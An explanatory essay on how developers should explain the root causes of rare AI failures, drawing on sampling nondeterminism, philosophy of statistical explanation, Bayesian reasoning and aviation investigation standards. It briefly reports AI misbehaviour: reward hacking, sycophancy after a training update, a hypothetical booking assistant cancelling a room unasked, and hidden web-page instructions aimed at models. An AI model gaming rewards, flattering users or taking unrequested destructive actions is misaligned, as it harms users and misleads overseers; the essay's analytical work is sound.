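# Standards for explaining the root causes of rare AI failures in incident reports

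## What a rare AI failure is, and what there is to explain

A root-cause explanation is an investigator's account of why a system failed. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) give such explanations after an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. They usually do so in a post-mortem, a published account of what happened, why, and what the developer changed afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a narrower definition of "incident" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which covers only events that lead to harm, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also counts near misses. The wider definition is better for studying causes, because a near miss and a disaster can have the same cause.

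Failures of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to explain than most software failures, because chance is part of how these models work.

### Sampling, and why a failure may not repeat

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next probabilities. A long reply takes hundreds of draws, and an unlikely one early on can change the rest of the reply. The same input can therefore produce an acceptable reply a thousand times and a harmful one once, even though nobody has changed the system.

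*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability of an input, *p*, as the probability that a reply sampled from it shows a specified behaviour. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand runs is 63%, so more than a third of testers who tried the input a thousand times would see none. Conversely, a thousand runs without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about three in a thousand.

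Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but the same request can still produce different replies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

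The same input can produce different replies because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how busy it is. Other people's requests can therefore change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When Thinking Machines substituted routines that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 replies were identical, though in a separate speed test the unoptimised version took about twice as long as the standard software. An investigator who re-sends a failing input to an ordinary server and gets a good reply has therefore learned little about whether the failure was real or what caused it.

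### Three senses of "rare"

Some failures are rare per request, meaning that an ordinary input has a small chance of going wrong each time it is run. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without any tricks to get around a refusal. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 sampled replies per request, it had answered 74% harmfully at least once. The exact percentages depend heavily on the accuracy of the automated judge that scored the replies. Over 10,000 replies, even a judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in ten thousand would mark most requests as failures. The safer conclusion is that a request can have a low but real probability of a harmful answer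 even when a single reply to it is safe.

Other failures are rare because the conditions that trigger them are rare. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a fictional report written to train engineers, describes a search service for Shakespeare's works. A fault in the service wastes a small amount of a memory-like resource whenever someone searches for a word Shakespeare never used. Few people search for such words, so nobody notices the fault. Then a newly discovered sonnet contains one, traffic rises 88-fold, and nearly every search fails. In this example, failure is close to certain once the conditions hold.

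An overall failure rate does not distinguish between the two. It is a sum over conditions:

overall rate = Σ P(condition) × P(failure, given the condition)

One failure per million requests may mean that every request carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one request in a million contains something that makes the system fail every time. Resending the failing input a thousand times would almost certainly produce no failures in the first case and a thousand in the second. Many real cases lie between these extremes. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so the rare condition behind a failure may be only a particular wording.

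"Rare" can also mean that nobody has seen the failure before, which depends on the records as much as on the system. OpenAI's researchers test a new model by having it write the next reply in conversations that users had with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a novel misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic was about 0.003%. At a billion requests a day, a failure just below that rate would still occur about 30,000 times daily.

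Predictions can also underestimate how often a known misbehaviour occurs. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning the training reward in a way the designers did not intend). The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that, across twelve models, estimates of how often a severe behaviour occurs varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. Calling a failure rare is not very informative unless the developer also gives a denominator (per request, per user, per day) and the kind of use in which the failures were counted.

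### Trigger, contributing factor and root cause

This section uses an invented example to define its terms. A hotel chain runs a booking assistant built on a language model, and its instructions include a line telling it to keep the calendar free of duplicate bookings. A guest who has booked two rooms for the same night, one for herself and one for her parents, writes to ask about breakfast, and the assistant cancels the parents' room. The hotel's engineers re-run the conversation 10,000 times in a copy of the system, and the assistant cancels the room in 40 runs. It cancels the room in none when they delete the line about duplicates, and in 15 when they keep the line but show full names on the booking list instead of surnames alone.

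The guest's message is the trigger, the immediate event that set off the failure. The surname-only list is a contributing factor because it made the failure more likely but was not enough to cause it. The line about duplicates is the root cause, the underlying condition whose removal should prevent a repeat.

Engineering organisations draw these distinctions slightly differently. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) uses "proximate cause" for the events and conditions immediately before the failure, and tells analysts to keep asking "why" until they reach organisational factors or run out of data. In its example, the lights go out because a fuse blew, the fuse blew because of a short circuit, and the wire shorted because the maintenance budget was too small. Of these causes, only the budget counts as a root cause. By that standard, the hotel's engineers have stopped too early and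 should ask who wrote the line about duplicates and why nobody tested it on guests with two rooms. Duphily's *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide* (2014), written for the American space industry, defines a root cause as one whose elimination would have prevented the failure from recurring.

Google's software engineers record a trigger and a root cause separately for each outage. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of post-mortems from 2010 to 2017, lists the release of a new program version as the trigger in 37% of outages and a configuration change in 31%. The most common categories of root cause are software (41%) and failures in the development process (20%). Recording the two separately is useful because a company cannot stop releasing software but can repair the weakness that a release exposed.

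All these definitions rest on a yes-or-no test. NASA tells analysts to ask of each candidate whether the outcome would have been prevented had someone corrected it, and to strike it off if the answer is no. Sampling spoils the test. Had the hotel's list shown full names, the parents' room would probably have been safe, but it would probably have been safe anyway, since the assistant left it alone in 9,960 runs of 10,000. What the engineers can measure is a change in the rate, and they must then judge how large a change earns the name of root cause. (Some accident investigators reject the idea of a root cause altogether, for reasons that have nothing to do with sampling.)

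### Three questions under one "why"

A guest who asks the hotel why its assistant cancelled her parents' room could be asking why this run failed when nearly all runs of the same conversation do not. She could also be asking why the assistant fails in 40 of 10,000 runs rather than in one or none, or why nothing stopped the cancellation once the assistant attempted it. The answer to the last question might be that the hotel asks guests to confirm a cancellation only for prepaid rooms, and this room was payable on arrival.

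The hotel can now give several true explanations, and any of them will pass for a complete answer. "The assistant cancelled the room because its instructions told it to remove duplicates" explains the rate of failure, although it reads as an explanation of this run, because the same instruction was in force in the 9,960 runs that went well. "The room was lost because our confirmation rule did not cover it" explains why a safeguard failed but not why the assistant tried to cancel anything. "This was a rare random error" may be the most that anyone can say about this run, because complete logs could show the token at which the reply turned towards cancelling and still show no reason for that draw beyond chance. It does not explain the rate, because every reply comes from random draws, including the good ones.

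In conventional software, the cause of a single failure usually also explains how often that failure happens. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an outage in which an automated process for retiring a few machines ran a second time and received an empty list of machines to erase. A bug made the program read the empty list as "no restriction", and within minutes it had begun wiping the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The program would do this again if given the same empty list, so the bug explains both the single event and its frequency. The safeguards still need a separate explanation. Google attributes the outage to the bug "combined with insufficient rate limits", which combines a fault and an inadequate safeguard in one causal statement. When a similar incident happened three years later, the repairs made after the first greatly reduced its extent. NASA separates faults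 from failed barriers by giving the barriers their own branch in the diagram of causes and asking separately why they failed.

Confidence in a cause is also different from the probability that the cause gives to the failure. The hotel's engineers may be almost sure, from the logs and the re-runs, that the line about duplicates helped cause the failure, even though the failure had only a 0.4% probability with that line in place. Philosophers disagree about whether a cause that leaves a failure improbable can explain it at all.

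### Where causes lie

Investigators have found causes of failures at every stage of making and running a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it can absorb falsehoods, private information or deliberately planted material. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Flawed scoring therefore produces flawed behaviour. For example, if users reward agreeable answers over correct ones, the model learns to flatter. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model became markedly sycophantic, and note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Training sets the model's internal numbers,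 so a fault there shifts probabilities across many conversations at once and is hard to trace to any one part of the training.

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, and a change to it takes effect immediately. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Scaffolding is the ordinary program code around the model that assembles its input and passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a booking system. If that code cuts off part of an error message, the model receives only the rest. The result also depends on the user's request and any documents or web pages the model reads, and a web page may contain instructions hidden there by an attacker.

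The last part of the system is serving, the hardware and software that run the model for many users together. The draws take place there, and the rounding effects in the Feynman experiment arose there. Ezell and colleagues do not include serving in their four main system factors (training data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding), though they describe the list as incomplete. They add a category of "cognitive errors", such as misunderstanding a request, which arise from the system and its context and are closest to the incident. Saying that the assistant mistook two rooms for one booking describes such an error, but the account must also include the line in the instructions.

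### Who reads the explanation

Google advises engineers to write for readers beyond their own team, who may include customers, and reports on AI failures have an even wider readership. The developer's engineers must decide what to change, and its managers must decide whether the system can stay in service while they do. A wrong cause can mislead both groups until the failure recurs, because investigators who rush to a probable cause tend to question it only then, as Duphily observes of space programmes. A business that has built a product on the model must decide whether to keep it, and needs to know how often the failure occurs in its own kind of use. Other developers want to know whether their systems share the fault. The person harmed, or a court, is more likely to ask about the single event and who should answer for it.

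Public authorities read incident reports to learn from past failures and to hold companies accountable for them. Wei and Heim, who draw this distinction in a comparison of incident reporting in nine American industries, find that few reporting systems manage both, because the prospect of a fine discourages candour. A regulator may respond to a report with an audit or a penalty. An agency without such powers can only spread the lesson, but companies may tell it more. Outside readers of both kinds usually depend on the developer for evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases seldom contain activity logs or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, and without these nobody outside the company can check which of several plausible causes produced the failure.

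## Whether a good explanation must make the failure likely

The hotel's line about duplicates made a cancellation only 0.4% likely. Whether it still explains the cancelled room depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1960s, mostly using diseases, coin tosses and radioactive atoms as examples.

Their argument concerns three classes of explanation. In a certainty explanation, the stated conditions guarantee the failure. Google's disk-wiping bug is an example, because the program would do the same thing every time it received an empty list. In a high-probability explanation, the conditions make the failure more likely than not. An example would be a fault that made an assistant fail nine times in ten. In a low-probability explanation, such as the hotel's, the failure remains improbable even given the conditions.

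### Explanation as grounds for expecting the event

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce that it happened from true premises, including at least one law of nature. This is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation*, repeats one of Hempel's simplest examples: a crystal of rock salt turned a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow. Hempel's reason for the model, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, is that such an argument shows that the event "was to be expected" in the circumstances.

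Many laws hold only in most cases, and Hempel added an inductive-statistical model of explanation to cover them. For example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. These premises do not guarantee his recovery, but they make it highly probable, which Hempel required of such explanations. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, quotes him as requiring a probability "fairly close to 1". Other philosophers take his threshold to be one half.

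A probability also depends on which facts go into it. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, supposes that 99% of people with glandular fever develop swollen lymph glands. If Jones has the disease and his glands swell, Hempel's model explains the swelling. Then a doctor finds that Jones had the disease once before without swelling, and that such patients have a 90% chance of having no swelling the next time. Hempel told investigators to use the narrowest class of cases that their knowledge supports, so his model no longer explains the swelling. Hempel accepted that a statistical explanation is always relative to what people know at the time.

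By Hempel's standard, the hotel cannot explain the cancellation. It could explain why at least one of a thousand such conversations ended in a cancellation, because the probability of that is 98%, but the guest was asking about one particular conversation.

### Chance processes and their unlikely results

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1969 that a chance process explains its unlikely results as well as its likely ones. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets ten tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Jeffrey held that once we know that the process is random and what its probabilities are, we know all there is to know about why the tails came up. We would explain any other sequence the same way, adding only that something probable or improbable had happened.

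Railton supports him with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. The same mechanism produces both results, so it would be strange if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Hempel's threshold would also let us explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped at any particular red place, because each has a probability of only 1%. Similarly, nearly every long reply from a language model is extremely improbable word for word, including the good ones, so whether a reply passes the threshold depends on how broadly the investigator describes it.

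Jeffrey made an exception for results so probable that we can treat them as certain, and in those "beautiful" cases he accepted Hempel's arguments as explanations. Railton objects that if explaining means understanding the process, even a probability near 1 should get no special treatment.

Salmon showed, against Hempel, that high probability is not enough for an explanation. One of his examples explains John Jones's recovery from a cold within a week by saying that he took vitamin C, and that almost all colds clear up within a week after vitamin C. Another explains why John Jones did not become pregnant by saying that he took his wife's birth control pills, and that no man who takes them becomes pregnant. Both arguments meet Hempel's conditions, but neither explains anything, because the outcome would have been just as probable without the vitamin or the pills. A developer can make the same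 mistake in a post-mortem if an assistant fails on a certain input 95% of the time and the developer blames last week's configuration change without checking that the failure rate was lower before it. The explanation gives the failure a high probability, but it may still be worthless because the change may not have affected the failure rate.

Salmon therefore replaced high probability with statistical relevance. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B in a population A if

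P(B, given A and C) ≠ P(B, given A).

On this model, an investigator explains an outcome by stating its overall probability, dividing the population into groups by every relevant factor, giving the probability in each group, and saying which group the case belongs to. For the streptococcus infection, the relevant factors are whether the patient took penicillin and whether the strain resists it. Patients who took penicillin for a non-resistant strain form one group, with its own recovery rate. All other patients form a single second group, because penicillin makes no difference to a resistant strain and resistance makes none to an untreated patient.

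On this model, it no longer matters how probable the outcome was or whether a factor raised or lowered that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with invented figures. If half of all patients recover quickly, but only 10% of untreated patients with a resistant strain do, the model lets us explain one such patient's quick recovery by citing his resistant strain and lack of treatment, even though they made it less likely. The same facts would equally explain his failure to recover. Salmon accepted both results. They are hard to accept in an incident report, where a safety filter that blocks most harmful replies would become part of the explanation of one that got through. The filter belongs in a full account of the failure rate, but nobody would name it as a cause of the failure.

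### An improbable event and its mechanism

Statistical relevance does not distinguish a cause from a symptom. A falling barometer is statistically relevant to bad weather but does not cause it. Railton therefore asked that an explanation describe the mechanism. His example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle during a short interval. Such nuclei have a mean life of about 6.5 billion years, so the probability of a decay in that interval is very small.

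In Railton's example, a uranium-238 nucleus emits an alpha particle. Classical mechanics forbids this, because the particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high, but quantum theory gives the particle a small probability of getting through. From quantum theory, a physicist can derive a law that every undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − exp(−λ*t*) of emitting an alpha particle in any interval of length *t*, where λ is a constant for that kind of nucleus. The physicist then deduces that this nucleus had that probability, because it was undisturbed uranium-238, and adds in parentheses that it did decay, which the deduction does not establish. Railton thinks this explains why the decay "improbably took place", and that anyone who demands more is asking for "chances without chance".

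Railton's model requires the law to be true of each individual case. He imagines that uranium nuclei come in two hidden types with different decay rates. An explanation using the average rate would then be false, even if it correctly predicted the behaviour of large samples. A language model's overall failure rate can mislead in the same way if only some wordings of a request ever lead to the failure.

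He also required the process to be truly indeterministic, and token sampling usually is not. Servers generally draw tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic routine whose output only looks random. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, notes that philosophers dispute whether deterministic systems have objective probabilities, though most still use coins as examples. An investigator can likewise treat token draws as chance. This gives the right failure rates because the generator's numbers are unrelated to what the guest wrote.

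### Mellor's defence of high probability

Mellor conceded to Jeffrey and Salmon that an explanation is not an inference, since the person explaining already knows that the event happened, and that it must use all the relevant facts available. He still held that a good explanation makes the event it explains probable, and he gave two arguments for this.

One argument that a good explanation must make the failure likely is that we ask why something happened when, for all we know, it might not have. A sufficient cause rules out that possibility. A cause that makes the event probable only reduces it, and a higher probability reduces it more. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, objects that this treats probability as a degree of necessity, which would require a measure of how far one set of facts partly entails another. There are infinitely many such measures and no principled way to choose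 between them. The choice is easier for a language model, because its failure rate can be measured by re-running it. But it remains doubtful that an event with a probability of 90% was in any sense nine-tenths forced to happen.

Mellor also argues that nothing explains an outcome if it would equally have explained the opposite. Explanations that make the outcome certain always pass this test, because true premises cannot entail both an outcome and its opposite. Jeffrey's and Salmon's accounts fail it, since whatever affects the probability of an outcome also affects the probability of its opposite. Mellor points out that smoking hardly seems to explain why someone did not get cancer. In the case of the ten tails, he holds that the coin's fairness explains why the tosses were not all heads but not why they were all tails. The run of tails may then have no explanation, even when nobody could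 learn anything more about it.

The test is a good one, but it does not require high probability. Mellor discusses a weedkiller that makes 80% of poison oak plants lose their leaves. Spraying explains why one plant lost its leaves but not why another kept them. He adds that this would still be so if the spray worked on only 40% of plants, because spraying would still raise the probability of leaf loss. A factor that raises the probability of an outcome cannot also raise the probability of its opposite, so it passes the test however small the final probability is. Mellor accepts that such a factor "helps to explain" the outcome, but reserves explanation in the full sense for probabilities above one half. By his standard, the hotel's line about duplicates helps to explain the cancellation, since it raised the probability from about zero to 0.4%.

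Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, draws on the practice of statistical physics to defend a milder position, that improbable outcomes have explanations but poorer ones than probable outcomes do. When someone removes the partition that confines a gas to one part of a box, the gas spreads evenly, which is overwhelmingly probable according to statistical mechanics. Physicists counted such behaviour as evidence for the theory. Strevens argues that if the theory explained improbable outcomes equally well, a gas that stayed in one part of the box would have supported it just as much, which nobody believes.

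Hayley Clatterbuck answered him with an example from genetics. In the textbook model, two brown-eyed parents who both carry the gene for blue eyes have a 25% chance of having a blue-eyed child. Geneticists judge Mendel's theory by whether that figure is correct, not by whether it is high. Woodward thinks both arguments fail to separate explanation from evidence. Gases virtually always spread, so a theory that makes spreading highly probable gets the probability right. That is evidence for the theory, whether or not it explains what any one gas did. Incident investigators can test a developer's account the same way, by comparing the failure rate it gives with the rate in re-runs. If re-runs fail 0.4% of the time, an account that gives 0.4% passes the test and one that gives 90% fails, even if it sounds satisfying.

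### Paresis, and failures that have only one cause

In 1959 Michael Scriven introduced an example that has been a problem ever since for the view that a good explanation must make the outcome likely. The disease paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never develop it. Philosophers often put the chance at 25% for the sake of argument. If Jones has paresis, his untreated syphilis seems to explain it, even though he was more likely not to develop it.

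Woodward accepts the explanation but denies that it depends on the 25% probability. Syphilis explains Jones's paresis because he would not have developed paresis without it, which we could know without having any idea of the probability. Smith, who has untreated syphilis, had a 75% chance of avoiding paresis and did, but nobody would say that syphilis explains why. Hempel's threshold gives the wrong answer about both men, since by that standard syphilis explains why Smith avoided paresis but not why Jones developed it. Under Salmon's relevance model, syphilis explains both outcomes equally.

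The case changes if paresis has another cause. Woodward supposes that some other condition gives Jones a 10% chance of the disease by itself, and that syphilis raises the chance to 35%. Jones might then have fallen ill without syphilis, so we can no longer tell whether syphilis or the other condition caused his illness.

The hotel's two findings differ in this way. Without the line about duplicates, the assistant cancelled the room in none of 10,000 runs, so the line closely resembles syphilis in Scriven's case. The match is imperfect because zero failures in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, and a few of every 40 cancellations might then have happened anyway. The surname-only list resembles syphilis in Woodward's altered case. The assistant still cancelled the room in 15 runs when the list showed full names, against 40 with surnames, so about 25 of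 every 40 cancellations are extra. If full names never cause a cancellation that surnames would have prevented, there is a 63% chance that this guest's parents would have kept their room had the list shown full names. The engineers can reasonably say that the line caused the cancellation, but only that the surname list probably did.

### Why this and not that

Someone who asks why a thing happened often has an alternative in mind. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, agrees with Jeffrey and Salmon that a cause can explain an event it leaves improbable. But he adds that a cause answers the question "why E rather than A?" only if it produced E, prevented A, and made E more probable than A.

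His example is an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and the rest red. If you draw a green ball, the contents of the urn explain why it is green rather than purple, since there are no purple balls. They do not explain why it is green rather than red, because red was four times as likely. A fair coin also does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. This is true even if you tossed it in place of a coin biased towards tails and so raised the chance of heads, which means that raising a probability is not enough here. In Scriven's case, syphilis explains why Jones, rather than a man without syphilis, has paresis, but not why Jones has paresis rather than not having it.

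The hotel's explanation is limited in the same way. The line about duplicates explains why a guest with two rooms lost a booking at this hotel rather than at one whose assistant had no such line. It cannot explain why the assistant cancelled the room instead of just answering the question about breakfast, because even with the line, the harmless answer was far more likely.

A deterministic account would answer that question too. Sober shows that a true deterministic theory explains every such contrast among a set of possible outcomes, while a true probabilistic one often explains only some. If you draw 1,000 balls from the urn, returning each one, and get 795 red and 205 green, the contents explain why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why any green ball was green rather than red. To explain every draw, you would need up to a thousand separate accounts of how the hand and balls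 moved. For a language model, such an account would list the random numbers the server drew and the exact order of its additions. It would explain the cancellation in this conversation, but an engineer could not use it to lower the failure rate, because the next conversation will have different numbers.

### Explaining the rate instead of the event

Woodward goes furthest in this dispute, arguing that a theory that assigns probabilities explains only those probabilities, not individual outcomes. In his view, explaining something means showing what it depends on, so that we can say how it would have differed under other conditions. Quantum theory does this for the probability that a particle gets through a barrier, because we can calculate how much that probability would fall if the barrier were higher or the particle slower. It does not do this for whether a given particle gets through, because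 the particle might still have got through if the probability had been lower, or failed to if it had been higher.

Woodward applies the argument even to near-certainties. He says physics explains why an ice cube in warm water has an overwhelming probability of melting, but not why it melts. Many readers will find this hard to believe. Woodward replies that if the melting of one ice cube puzzles us, learning that nearly all of them melt only makes the puzzle more general. An account of what the high probability depends on does help, and his view allows for one. It also allows for ordinary causal explanations, such as the one that cites Jones's syphilis, because these rest on what would have happened without the cause and not on a probability.

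Woodward and Railton disagree less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Railton's deduction also ends with a probability, and he admits that it explains only that probability without the parenthetical remark that the event happened. They would ask an investigator for the same evidence, and differ over whether adding that remark turns an explanation of the chance into an explanation of the event. Hempel also allowed explanations of rates, which deduce a narrower statistical law from a broader one. A developer who explains why a failure has a probability of 0.4%, and what would change that figure, is therefore making a much more defensible claim than one who claims to have explained a single failure.

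### How sure to be of the cause

The philosophers mostly took the cause as known and asked what it explained. An investigator starts with the failure and has to find the cause, so the probability of the cause given the failure also matters. In Scriven's case, the probability of paresis given syphilis is 25%, but the probability of syphilis given paresis is 100%, so a doctor can be certain of the cause even though it was unlikely to lead to the disease.

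The same distinction applies to AI failures. P(failure, given the cause) describes the system, and engineers can estimate it with re-runs. P(cause, given the evidence) is the investigator's confidence in the cause, and it changes as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, connects them. It is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

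The odds compare two rival explanations, and odds of 9 to 1 for one of them mean it has a probability of 90%. The odds before the evidence come from base rates, which are how often each suspected cause is present in general. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose a known fault in a chatbot's serving system affects one request in 10,000 and makes a certain failure 90% likely. When the fault is absent, ordinary sampling produces the same failure once in a million requests. A user reports the failure, and nobody has checked whether the fault affected that request. Before taking the failure into account, the odds that it did are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by one in a million, or 900,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 90 to 1 in favour of the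 fault, a probability of about 99%.

In 10 million requests, the fault affects 1,000 and causes 900 failures, while ordinary sampling causes about 10, so the fault accounts for 900 of about 910 failures. The table repeats this count for rarer versions of the same fault.

| Requests the fault touches | Failures from the fault, per 10 million requests | Failures from ordinary sampling | Probability that the fault caused a given failure |
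|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

In every row, the fault makes the failure 90% likely and the likelihood ratio is 900,000. Only the base rate changes, which lowers the investigator's confidence from near certainty to 8%. A report that gave only the 90% figure would read the same in all four cases.

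Mellor supported his view partly by noting that it fits the maximum likelihood principle, the rule of inferring whatever makes the known facts most probable. An investigator who followed that rule would blame the fault in every row of the table, and in the last row would be wrong about eleven times in twelve. Investigators can easily make this mistake, because finding a fault that nearly always produces the failure feels more like a discovery than attributing the failure to ordinary sampling, which can seem like an excuse.

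Further evidence can make a rare cause the probable one. Suppose that the fault affects one request in 10 million and leaves a mark in the logs of 99% of those requests, while the same mark appears in 1% of other requests for unrelated reasons. If the failed request has the mark, the investigator multiplies the odds again, by 99, and the probability that the fault was responsible rises from 8% to 90%. This assumes that an ordinary failure is no more likely than any other request to carry the mark. Usually only developers have such logs, so they and outsiders can reach different but equally reasonable conclusions about the same failure.

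The result depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and investigators rarely know that ordinary sampling causes a failure only once in a million requests. If they have run 100,000 requests without the fault and seen no failures, they know only that the rate is probably below three in 100,000. Ordinary sampling could then cause up to 300 failures in 10 million requests, and confidence in the more common fault, which affects one request in 10,000, could be as low as 75%. The calculation also covers only the listed causes. If an unknown second fault caused another 900 failures, the 99% would fall to about 50%.

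An investigator who studies only the failures will tend to overestimate how strongly a suspected cause produces them, because successful requests are evidence too. Woodward imagines a coin that lands heads in six of ten tosses. The result is about 18 times as probable if the coin is fair as if it has a 90% chance of heads. If high probabilities explained best, we should still suppose that the coin is heavily biased, because that would explain each of the six heads better, but this ignores the four tails.

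### When a low-probability explanation wins

Suppose someone at the hotel proposes a different cause. The booking system occasionally corrupts a record so that two rooms appear as one booking entered twice, and the assistant then always cancels one of them. This certainty explanation makes the cancellation 250 times as probable as the line about duplicates does, since that line leads to a cancellation only 0.4% of the time. But the system corrupts only one record in 100,000, whereas the engineers know that the line was in force in this conversation. The low-probability explanation is therefore 400 times as likely to be the right one. In general, an investigator should multiply how probable each cause was by how probable it made the failure, and compare the products.

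After a failure, someone can always invent an explanation that makes the failure certain. For example, they could say that the server happened to draw one of the sets of random numbers that lead to a cancellation. Such a set makes the cancellation certain, but only 0.4% of the possible sets lead to one, so the product of the two probabilities is still 0.4%. The explanation assumes something exactly as improbable as the event it was meant to explain.

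Other explanations are too vague to make any outcome certain or improbable. "The assistant was trying to be helpful" would fit a cancelled room booking, an unchanged one or a free upgrade. If an explanation makes the failure just as probable as its rivals do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the failure doesn't change the odds between them. Mellor had a similar complaint about Freudians, who seemed able to explain any outcome of psychoanalysis. "Language models sometimes make random errors" has the same weakness unless it comes with a rate, since it fits one cancellation in a million conversations as easily as one in ten.

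An explanation that makes the failure unlikely can look just as evasive, but it can be refuted. The hotel's engineers gave one failure rate with the line about duplicates and another without it, and 10,000 more runs of each kind could prove them wrong.

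## How accident investigators state causes: aviation boards and the 2018 Uber crash

The hotel's engineers could re-run one conversation 10,000 times, but air crash investigators usually have incomplete evidence about a single event that nobody can repeat. Their main institutions have chosen different ways to word causal findings under these conditions.

### Annex 13

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under the 2001 edition, quoted in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex defines causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or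 a combination thereof, which led to the accident", and the final report should list both the immediate causes and the deeper ones in the system.

The phrase "led to" gives investigators no test for identifying a cause. ICAO's reporting manual advises them to state a cause without qualification when they are certain, and to add "probable" or "likely" when they are only reasonably sure. These qualifiers express only how confident investigators are in the cause.

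In 2008 ICAO took up a proposal to replace "causes" with "contributing factors". Annex 13 now uses both terms and defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or the severity of its consequences. This definition suits language models well because it requires only a change in probability.

### Probable cause

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, ends its major reports with a statement of "probable cause". According to Sarsfield and colleagues' *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of the agency, its manual for investigators defines this as the conditions or events that "most probably caused the accident to occur". "Probable" again expresses confidence that something caused this accident, so a probable cause may be something that hardly ever leads to one.

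Sarsfield and colleagues also found that the more public attention an accident attracted, the more certainty the NTSB and the companies involved demanded, at times close to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Probable" therefore may not have meant the same thing from one NTSB report to another.

### The Australian test

The ATSB tried to solve that problem by defining the word numerically. In 1983 a tribunal had criticised the ATSB's predecessor for listing a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident. The predecessor then listed "significant factors" instead, but its investigators generally included a factor only if they were nearly certain it was connected to the accident. Most reports therefore listed technical faults and pilots' actions, and rarely anything about the organisations behind them.

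Under the test that the ATSB published in 2008, a contributing factor is an event or condition that increases risk and meets one of three conditions. If it had not occurred or existed at the relevant time:

- the accident or incident would probably not have occurred, or
- its harmful consequences would probably not have occurred or been as serious, or
- another contributing factor would probably not have occurred or existed.

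The agency's current *Investigation report terminology* keeps this wording almost unchanged. "Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%. The number comes from a scale that the ATSB adopted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007.

| Term | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | more than 99% |
| Very likely | more than 90% |
| Likely, probable | more than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
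| Unlikely | less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | less than 10% |
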